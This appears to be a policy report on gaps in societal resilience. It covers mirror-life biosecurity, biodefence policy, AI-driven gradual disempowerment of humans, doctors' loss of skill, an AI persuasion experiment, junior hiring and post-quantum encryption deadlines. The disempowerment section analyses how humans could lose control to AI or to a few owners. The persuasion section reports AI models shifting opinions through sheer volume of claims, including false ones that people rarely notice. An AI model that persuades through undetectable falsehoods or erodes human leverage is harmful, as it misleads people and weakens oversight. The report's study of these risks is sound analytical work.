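Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form of amino acids and its DNA from the right-handed form of a sugar. A *mirror organism*, which nobody can yet make, would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a 300-page technical report arguing that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to digest one. *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that people might be unable to detect or stop a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory.

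The last two of the three defence layers would then be close to useless, so nearly all protection has to come from stopping anyone from creating and releasing such an organism. Prevention would also mean giving up unusually little, because mirror bacteria have no important known use. Mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, may be useful as drugs, but scientists can study them without building a living cell.

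*Biological risk from the mirror world* (2024) points out that mirror bacteria might pose a much smaller threat than the scientists fear, or none. In *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who would like more evidence before they restrict research. Many of the apparent gaps in knowledge are the technical barriers that stop anyone from making mirror life, so filling them would bring the threat closer. Research could also give false reassurance. Fady and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have therefore drawn up a list of questions that scientists can investigate safely.

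Studies of how the world would respond to a mirror organism are generally safer than studies that solve a problem in making one. Computer models of how such an organism might spread through soil belong mostly to the safer kind. The distinction won't always be clear, and someone other than the scientists who want to do the work should decide.

Scientists disagree about how strict the rules on mirror life should be. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a statement at a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while the UK's research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a proposal for "evidence gates", scientific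 milestones that would trigger a review of the rules.

*Mirror Life*, a sceptical blog post, argues that earlier scares about biology led to calls for bans, but the feared disasters never came. It favours safeguards and close monitoring over a ban on research. This is a good argument for protecting work on mirror molecules but a weak one for making mirror organisms, because people could contain the earlier technologies and might not be able to contain these organisms. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is by a researcher who used to work on mirror molecules that could one day have supported a mirror cell. After joining the early discussions of the risk and finding no sure way to make mirror organisms safe, the researcher began to argue against creating them.

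Most of these people would be satisfied with a ban on creating mirror organisms if it still allowed other research on mirror molecules. The conference's condition is hard to apply, because the most convincing test of whether a mirror organism is safe would be to make one. The condition may therefore amount to a ban for a long time, which seems right while there is so little to gain.

### The Belfer programme and present policy

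Sherwood-Randall and colleagues combine most of these measures in a strategy they call "deterrence by resilience". Threats of punishment work badly against biological attacks, because it can take years to identify the attacker. If a country can detect an outbreak early, limit the damage and recover quickly, an attacker has less to gain.

| Area | What the Belfer report proposes | US policy in mid-2026 |
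| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA orders | Mandatory screening of orders and customers | Mainly a condition of federal funding |
| Risky research | One law for public and private laboratories | The revised federal policy is overdue |
| Detection | A trust fund and contracts of five to ten years | Emergency money and annual budgets |
| Tracing the source | A permanent service to identify engineered pathogens | Research, but no effective national service |
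| Emergency production | Companies pledge laboratories, factories and computing in advance | A stockpile and emergency powers that officials often use too late |
| Work abroad | Rejoin global health bodies and form new partnerships | Withdrawal from the WHO, with some new money for CEPI |

Deterrence works only on attackers who weigh costs and benefits, so it would do little to stop Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and nothing to stop a natural virus. The measures are useful even if they deter no one. A wastewater network, for example, gives several days' warning of an outbreak.

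Tracing an attack to its source is probably the least developed part of biological defence. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified which laboratory had engineered a piece of DNA in 81.9 per cent of cases. However, the sequences were of a type common in research, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say a system for dangerous pathogens would need 10 to 100 times more data. Faster detection and cleaner air would save lives whether or not anyone found the culprit, so they seem a better use of a limited budget.

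Congress has moved slowly. The Belfer report lists 19 biosecurity bills from the current Congress, including the one on DNA screening. By August 2026, committees had formally considered and amended only two of them, and neither chamber had voted on any.

Some of the programme doesn't need a new law. The White House could use its existing powers to set targets for how much of the population to monitor and how quickly to detect an outbreak. The United States has no agreed national figure for either.

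## Gaps in institutions, livelihoods and human skills

Unlike a pandemic or a blackout, some harms from technology have no clear starting date, even in hindsight. Doctors may slowly lose a skill because software does the work for them, or employers may hire slightly fewer beginners each year. These harms don't prompt an emergency response because no single month looks like an emergency.

Slow harms are hard to map partly because measuring a loss requires a starting point and a normal level. Suppose doctors at a clinic, working without software, find growths in 28 per cent of patients, and that rate then falls by half a percentage point a year. A manager who investigates only when the rate drops 2 points from the year before will never investigate, even though it falls to 22 per cent after 12 years. A manager who compared each year with the first would investigate in year four. But somebody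 has to choose the baseline, and people often disagree about what was normal. For example, graduate hiring in 2026 looks much worse compared with the boom of 2022 than with an average year.

People may also be glad to lose a skill, as few adults miss doing long division by hand. On the working definition, a lost skill is a gap only if people would need it in some stated shock, and calculators rarely all fail together. Reading medical scans is different if most hospitals use the same software, because one failure could leave them all needing the old skill at once. The shock may come many years after the skill is lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this pattern, in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

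Expert opinions, such as those in Elon University's 2026 canvass on AI, can suggest which losses to look for but don't measure them. The canvass didn't use a representative sample, so the share of participants who hold a view doesn't show how common it is among experts in general, let alone whether it is right.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument about slow harm, which is that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power.

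Institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that institutions can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, a strike would achieve little, and a police force made up of machines could not refuse to fire on a crowd.

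This invented example shows how a government's sources of revenue can affect its incentives. A government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from people's earnings and 20 from AI companies. A proposed policy would cut people's earnings by 10 per cent and raise AI profits by 20 per cent. Revenue would fall to 72 + 24 = 96, so the government has a reason to reject the policy. If people supplied only 20 units and AI companies 80, the same policy would raise revenue to 18 + 96 = 114, even though it would harm voters just as much.

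Competition can drive this shift without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval may lose business to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human officers may fear an enemy that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that an attempt to fix one institution can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people become more dependent on it at a time when it needs them less.

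Their main real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. The comparison is helpful, but political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are already strong, which is a reason to strengthen them before governments depend heavily on AI.

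### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own companies and land, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. The likely result would be extreme inequality among humans. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers warning them about it. He guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

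One reply is that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who is robbed of her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. A head of state may also have less control than the title suggests. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

Davidson is probably right that a concentration of power is the more likely outcome. But most citizens would lose their leverage whether power passed to a few owners or to no human at all, so the difference would matter little to them. His objection therefore weakens the case for expecting human extinction more than the case that there is a gap.

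He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI system could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. This seems right for many decisions, so the number of decisions AI makes is a poor measure of harm. He also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so much of the work can wait until the problem is clearer and better AI can help. This is less convincing, because people would respond through votes, strikes and wages, and these would be losing their force.

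In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat society as too passive, with each change reinforcing the next and hardly anyone organising to stop it. He expects protest movements, political conflict and sudden reversals, possibly before the technology arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. Workers and voters have often changed how societies use a new technology, which supports his view. But this isn't very reassuring, because years of severe conflict would themselves be a shock to society, even if they prevented disempowerment.

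### Limits on delegating public decisions

Ordinary people lack the power to make an institution change what it does. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of this gap, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. The last is weak because laws were growing longer well before AI. More direct indicators would be how often people who challenge an automated decision get it changed, and how many days that takes.

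Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why this matters, even though it used simple arithmetic rather than advanced AI. From 2015 the government automatically compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly found debts for many people with irregular work. Officials had previously done more of the checking, but now recipients had to prove they didn't owe the money. Tribunal members were ruling against individual debts by 2017, but those who had noticed the error couldn't stop the scheme, which ran until late 2019. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

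Requiring a human to approve each decision is not enough. An official who must approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably agree with the software nearly every time. A useful rule would set a minimum review time for serious cases, give the official authority to refuse, and suspend the system if appeals succeed unusually often.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Limits on AI in a particular public service are more promising, because a welfare office has no foreign competitor to take its customers if it spends an extra ten minutes on a case.

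### Skills that fade with disuse

Whole institutions are hard to measure, but a single skill can be easier. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to a news report, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* (Reiss), four Polish centres began using AI to detect growths in late 2021, and the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022.

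The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. If the fall is real and typical, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every thousand patients they examined without AI.

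It is less clear that AI caused the fall. The study was observational, and the researchers didn't compare the centres with similar ones that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. With AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the original rate. Since AI usually raises detection, this is some evidence that the patients or the workload had changed as well. The study covered only 19 doctors, all very experienced, so it provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

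But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software. Doctors could gain or lose skill, depending on whether they look first and then check the screen or wait for the software to mark something. In a press release on Scimex, Budzyń and colleagues stress the limits of their study's design and call for more research. Their study is a good reason to measure the skill, but not to switch off the software.

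Using AI may be worthwhile even if it causes some loss of skill. Suppose AI raises doctors' detection rate from 28 to 34 per cent while it works, but the rate falls to 22 per cent when it doesn't. Patients do better on average as long as the software works more than half the time. But if an attack or a bad update removes it from every hospital for a month, detection is 6 points lower during that month than if nobody had adopted AI. The gap is the lack of people who can work competently during an outage, and a high average detection rate can hide it. The same applies to the AI that electricity and water companies use.

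Hospitals could watch for this by measuring how well doctors detect growths without help. A hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 22 per cent. A doctor who does 300 a year could lose the skill long before anyone could tell from her results alone, so hospitals should pool their results. They could also test doctors on recorded examinations, which puts no patient at risk but doesn't test how well they handle the camera.

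*Practice without AI* is the obvious remedy, and there is some evidence about it from aviation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to handle the aircraft and scan the instruments had held up fairly well after long use of automation, but many struggled to keep track of their position or recognise a failed instrument. Practice should therefore cover judgement as well as hand skills. Nobody yet knows how many sessions a doctor needs, or whether practice would have prevented the fall in Poland.

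Practice doesn't help if there are too few people to do the work. A hospital that needs to read 300 scans a day might employ six doctors who each read 50. With AI, four doctors can read 75 each, so the hospital doesn't replace the next two who leave. When the software fails, the remaining four can read only 200 scans a day, and 100 patients a day wait longer. *Fallback staffing* could mean paying for two extra doctors, sharing a reserve with other hospitals, or deciding in advance which scans can wait. A shared reserve is the cheapest way to add staff, but it fails if the other hospitals have lost the same software.

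### Judgement under persuasion

Voters also need to be able to judge an argument, a skill that AI might overwhelm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

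| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for time to research them. They also had good reason to try hard, since the best performers won up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

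AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could also barely tell when a partner had made things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling of having been lied to was only 0.05.

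In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So AI can change behaviour as well as survey answers, though donating a few pence is a much smaller decision than choosing how to vote.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders detectably affected a new decision about donating.

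These results leave the effect on elections quite uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test how people vote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments by Lin and colleagues in which AI did persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, mostly with facts and evidence. But a campaign has to find its own audience. Participants in the British study were paid to take part, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign reached 5 per cent of voters this way months before an election, a lasting shift of 1.9 points among them would move average opinion by about 0.1 points. If it reached them in the final week and the effect didn't fade, average opinion would move by about 0.65 points. Neither figure converts directly into votes, and a rival campaign with the same software might cancel much of the shift. The shift could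 still matter in a very close race, or if people talked politics with the same chatbot every day. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

People lack a way to check claims as fast as AI makes them. If a 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, checking them at two minutes each would take 74 minutes. A useful indicator would be a yearly test in which volunteers talk to an AI that mixes true and false claims, then say which ones they believe. The researchers would have to correct the false claims afterwards. A widening gap between how persuasive the AI is and how well people spot its errors would be a warning.

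*Content provenance* means attaching a secure record of where a picture, video or text came from. It can help to expose a forged video of a candidate, but it doesn't show whether an argument is true. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. The evidence for *media literacy* is somewhat better. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2020 that a short list of tips made Americans about 27 per cent better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones. The tips didn't work in a rural sample in India. Spotting a false headline is also easier than answering a fluent opponent who makes a new claim every few seconds.

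The experiments also suggest slowing the AI down, for example by having messaging services limit how much automated accounts write in political conversations. This wouldn't stop a campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own website, and it would also slow useful answers. Accuracy varied widely between the models, and some were more accurate than the humans, so an accurate chatbot could leave people better informed. Publishing regular accuracy tests of popular chatbots would probably do more good than a general warning to distrust AI.

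### The first job

The clearest warning about livelihoods comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in data up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

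Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that AI destroyed 19 per cent of the exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because companies hired fewer of them, and it was concentrated in work where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

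Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating a causal effect. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Their main sample includes only companies that survived throughout the period, and few of those companies are very small.

Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Junior staff are harder to train from a distance, so companies that moved online may have stopped hiring them. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did, based on job postings and new hires in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The two explanations are hard to separate because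 jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, and the correlation between them was 0.7. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have begun falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, which AI can't easily explain.

Unemployment figures also show little sign of disruption from AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Fairlie and Wu, and by the OECD, as finding no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after the new AI models arrived. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among recent US graduates at just over 5 per cent, though the gap between them and older graduates seems to be growing. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among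 young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

The gap in the payroll data could be real even though unemployment hasn't spiked. In the past, 40 of every 100 graduates might have found work in exposed occupations. If that number falls by 19 per cent, to about 32, and the other eight take jobs in shops or restaurants, unemployment doesn't change. But those eight may earn less for years and never learn the work they trained for.

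Both explanations are probably partly right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after accounting for remote work and widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, years after the main shift to working from home. These findings fit the AI explanation somewhat better, but they don't prove that AI is the cause. The best evidence would come from comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, but such cases are rare.

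A society can prepare without settling the cause, but it lacks a way for people to earn an income and gain experience when the usual first jobs disappear. Losing those jobs also reduces the later supply of skilled workers. If a company normally hires 20 beginners a year and half eventually become senior staff, a 19 per cent cut in that hiring leaves it with about eight new senior staff a year instead of ten. Nobody would notice the shortage for perhaps a decade, and by then it could not be fixed quickly.

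Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses payroll data to track employment by age and exposure to AI, which could serve as an early indicator. Hiring rates would give an earlier warning than unemployment. Job advertisements are quick to collect but less reliable, because companies sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that US entry-level postings fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026 while senior ones rose by 14.7 per cent. A government could act when both the payroll data and its own surveys showed the gap between junior and senior workers widening for several quarters.

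### Income insurance and retraining

Income insurance helps people who lose a job and have to take one that pays less. A US scheme for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid part of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues compared workers just above and below the eligibility age, and found that eligible workers were more likely to be employed soon afterwards. This is good evidence for insurance after a redundancy, but such insurance doesn't suit the present pattern very well, because a graduate who was never hired has no old wage to insure. Paid apprenticeships or a temporary subsidy for first jobs would reach that graduate, although some of the money would go to companies that would have hired anyway.

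Evidence on retraining is mixed. Randomised trials of some US programmes that screened applicants and trained them for particular local industries found earnings gains of more than 10 per cent. A large trial of general federally funded training found little or no gain over 30 months. The successful programmes worked closely with employers who had vacancies, which is harder to do when nobody knows which jobs AI will affect next. If AI masters a skill one year into a two-year course, students will finish with debt and no advantage from the training.

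Short courses tied to a real vacancy are safer than long courses based on a forecast. Employers could also keep more training in-house by letting beginners do some tasks that AI could do faster. A single company has little reason to pay for this, since a competitor can hire the trained worker away. Sharing the funding across an industry would partly solve that problem and help maintain the supply of people who can work when the software fails.

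## Deciding which gaps come first

No country can afford to close every gap at once. A city council with money for one project may have to choose between generators for its shelters, more trained operators for its water pumps and better air filters for its care homes. It is more useful to rank the measures that would narrow the gaps than to rank the gaps by size, because a huge gap may be prohibitively expensive to narrow when a small one may cost almost nothing to close.

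### What a measure is worth

Ranking a measure takes four estimates: how much loss it would avert, what it costs, what other people will do anyway, and when it has to be ready. The first two give a rate of return. Here are two gaps with invented numbers:

| | Gap A | Gap B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the shock each year | 2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Loss if it happens | $100 billion | $10,000 billion |
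| Expected loss per year | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of the loss that the measure averts | 30 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Expected loss averted per year | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the measure per year | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Return | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Gap A could be a long failure of hospital computers in one region, and Gap B a severe engineered pandemic. The measure for Gap B comes first because it costs half as much as the one for Gap A and averts only slightly less loss.

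The other two estimates can change this. If there is a 50% chance that hospitals would pay for A's measure without any help, public money has only a 50% chance of making a difference, and A's expected return falls to 1.5 to 1. If B's measure takes four years to build and spending starts immediately, it would avert $3 billion over ten years for $1 billion, a return of 3 to 1. The true return would be lower still if the danger is greatest in the first four years, as it could be when the adaptation buffer is short.

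### When the order reverses

B's probability is close to a guess. If the true figure is 0.02 per cent a year, the expected loss falls to $2 billion, the measure averts $0.1 billion, and the return is only 1 to 1, so A comes first. The two measures tie when B's probability is 0.06 per cent, and nobody can reliably tell 0.06 from 0.1 per cent for an event that has never happened. Past incidents can at least help to estimate A's probability of 2 per cent, or about once in 50 years.

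A ranking should therefore show ranges. A *sensitivity test* changes one estimate at a time to see which ones matter. If B's cost ranges from $0.08 billion to $0.15 billion, its return is between about 3 and 6, and B never falls behind A. If B's probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, its return is between 0.5 and 15. Refining the probability estimate might therefore be worthwhile, but further work on the cost would be a waste of time.

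A planner can also estimate what that work is worth. With $0.1 billion a year, the planner can buy all of B's measure or half of A's. Half of A's averts $0.3 billion, assuming that half the money does half the good. B's averts $0.5 billion or $0.1 billion, depending on which probability is right, for an average of $0.3 billion if both are equally likely. A planner who knew the right probability would choose B in the first case and A in the second, averting $0.4 billion on average. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $0.1 billion a year. Few studies of rare catastrophes settle a question so fully, but even a partial answer could be worth the cost of the study.

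When no study can help, planners can look for *robust* measures, which do acceptably well in every plausible scenario. A's measure is robust because it returns 3 to 1 whatever is true of B. But a planner who funded only robust measures would nearly always neglect the rarest and worst shocks, since their ranges are the widest. Setting aside a fixed part of the budget for measures like B's seems a sensible compromise.

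### Mosca's inequality

Encryption shows how much the date can matter. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It protects online banking, hospital records and software updates. According to CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption*, the mathematical problems it relies on would take conventional computers thousands of years to solve, but a powerful enough quantum computer might solve them in hours. No quantum computer that powerful is known to exist.

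Attackers don't have to wait for one. They can copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gives a simple test for whether this is a problem:

X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and Z is the number of years until a machine can break the current encryption. If X + Y is greater than Z, the gap already exists.

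For example, if a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and the machine is 12 years away, the hospital is already late, because 10 + 8 is more than 12. The records it sends today are safe, because they stop being sensitive in year 10. But a record it sends in year 3 with the old encryption must stay secret until year 13, a year after the machine arrives. A record it sends in year 8, just before the replacement is finished, will be readable for the last 6 of the 10 years it should be secret. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to replace its encryption within 2 years.

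Mosca also describes a worse case, in which Y alone is greater than Z. The machine then arrives while organisations still depend on the old methods, and there is no quick fix. Attackers could also forge *digital signatures*, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. But Mosca warns that rushing to replace the old methods is expensive and disruptive, and tends to leave new weaknesses.

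### Official dates and expert estimates

The replacement, *post-quantum cryptography*, uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not thought able to solve efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first three standards in August 2024. Governments have since set dates for adopting them:

| Who | What should happen | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
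| EU countries | Draw up national plans | End of 2026 |
| UK organisations | Find all the encryption they need to replace, and make a plan | 2028 |
| US federal agencies | Change how their most sensitive systems agree on keys | End of 2030 |
| UK organisations | Finish the most urgent replacements | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Change the digital signatures on those systems | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies and UK organisations | Finish everything | 2035 |

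The first US deadlines come from an executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The order also directs regulators to propose a rule giving government contractors a deadline of the end of 2030. The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, and the European one from Palo Alto Networks' *NIST and PQC Readiness*. NIST said in an October 2026 report that it will discourage the old methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035.

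These dates are ambitious. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. Counting from 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044 at that pace. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka mevcut şifreleme sistemlerini tehdit ediyor*, a Turkish news report, says US government auditors found that none of 24 agencies had finished and only one was on track for 2030.

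These deadlines may also be too late for some data. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a quantum computer being able to break today's public-key encryption at 28 to 49 per cent within 10 years and 51 to 70 per cent within 15. An agency could meet the US deadline and still send a file with the old encryption in December 2030. If the file must stay secret for 10 years, it needs protection until December 2040, roughly when the experts' 15-year period ends. By their estimate, the file is more likely than not to become readable before then.

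These are 26 experts' opinions rather than measurements, and experts who work on quantum computers may be too hopeful about them. Estimates of the machine's size give another view. Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing in November 2026*, lists recent estimates from 19,397 to 500,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, while two machines now in service have 98 and 120. Heffernan promotes a post-quantum product, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but he also reports the estimates' weak points. The machine in the lowest estimate would take 25.7 days for each attempt, and another estimate assumes a type of qubit that nobody has built.

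Some engineers now plan around 2029 instead of 2035. Google aims to finish its own migration that year, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, works to the same date and wants software to warn users whenever two computers agree on a key in the old way. He argues that it is very hard to be sure that nothing sent over the connection has to stay secret for more than three years.

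The inequality also helps decide what to replace first. A hospital's patient records should come before its canteen menus, because the menus have an X of zero. Equipment that nobody can update, such as some sensors, deserves early attention too. If a water company buys such a sensor in 2027 and keeps it for 20 years, the company could be left with the old encryption until 2047. A small firm that uses ordinary phones and browsers should get most of the change through routine updates. Such updates probably explain much of the progress so far, such as the 73 per cent of human traffic on Cloudflare's network that already uses post-quantum encryption.

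### Encryption measures that don't depend on a date

The new standards might have weaknesses of their own. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic reported that an algorithm it had developed had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the main ones. An organisation that spent its whole budget on adopting those standards by 2030 could have to replace them too.

A *hybrid* system protects against this by using old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both. *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that NIST allows hybrid systems and compares them to two padlocks on one door. They need more computing power, but they help both if the quantum computer arrives early and if a new standard fails.

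Making a list of where an organisation uses encryption is even more robust. Hudson points out in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that the list helps whenever someone discovers a flaw or retires an algorithm, even if the quantum computer never comes. He has a stake in the subject as president of the company behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but the PHP emergency raised the same problem, because PHP is an unlisted part of many products. The list should come first because every later step depends on it and it is worth making under almost any forecast.

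### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charities often have to compare problems before anyone has proposed a specific measure. Many of them ask how *important* a problem is, how *tractable* it is, and how *neglected*. Founders Pledge recommends resilience to AI risks on all three grounds. Put as a formula, the rule is

benefit = importance × tractability × (extra money ÷ money already spent)

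Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by each 1 per cent increase in spending. If solving a problem would save $2 billion a year, and a 10 per cent increase in spending solves 2 per cent of it, tractability is 0.2. In a field with $50 million in spending, an extra $10 million is a 20 per cent increase, which would solve 4 per cent of the problem and save $80 million a year. In a field with $500 million in spending, the same money would save $8 million a year.

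This rule splits the earlier cost-effectiveness calculation into three parts, so it has the same weaknesses, plus another. People may have neglected a problem because they tried to solve it and failed. Low current spending then makes the problem look attractive, even though its tractability figure should be close to zero. The rule also doesn't account for deadlines, and it is useful for little more than making a shortlist.

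### Measures that help in several places

A planner who works through the gaps one by one will undervalue a measure that narrows several of them. A town might face four shocks, each with an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a fuel reserve that would cut the loss from each by 10 per cent. For each shock, a specialised measure at the same price would cut the loss from that shock alone by 25 per cent. If the planner considers one shock at a time, the specialised measure looks better every time, because it saves $2.5 million a year and the fuel reserve saves $1 million. But the fuel reserve saves $4 million a year across all four shocks, more than any one of the specialised measures.

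The same reasoning favours fixing whatever many services share, such as a common supplier or a piece of free software. Encryption is shared in an unusual way, because both ends of a connection have to change. In CNA's report, Mike Wilkes of the security company Aikido compares the change to a relay race in which every runner must carry the baton. JPMorgan has warned that it may not finish before the threat becomes real. It has also warned that its links with other organisations' systems could put it at risk, and a bank can't remove that risk through its own spending.

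Some measures are worth little by themselves, such as generators for shelters that have no trained staff. If the council ranks the generators and the training separately, both may come near the bottom, although the two together would be excellent value. Measures that depend on each other should therefore be ranked as a package.

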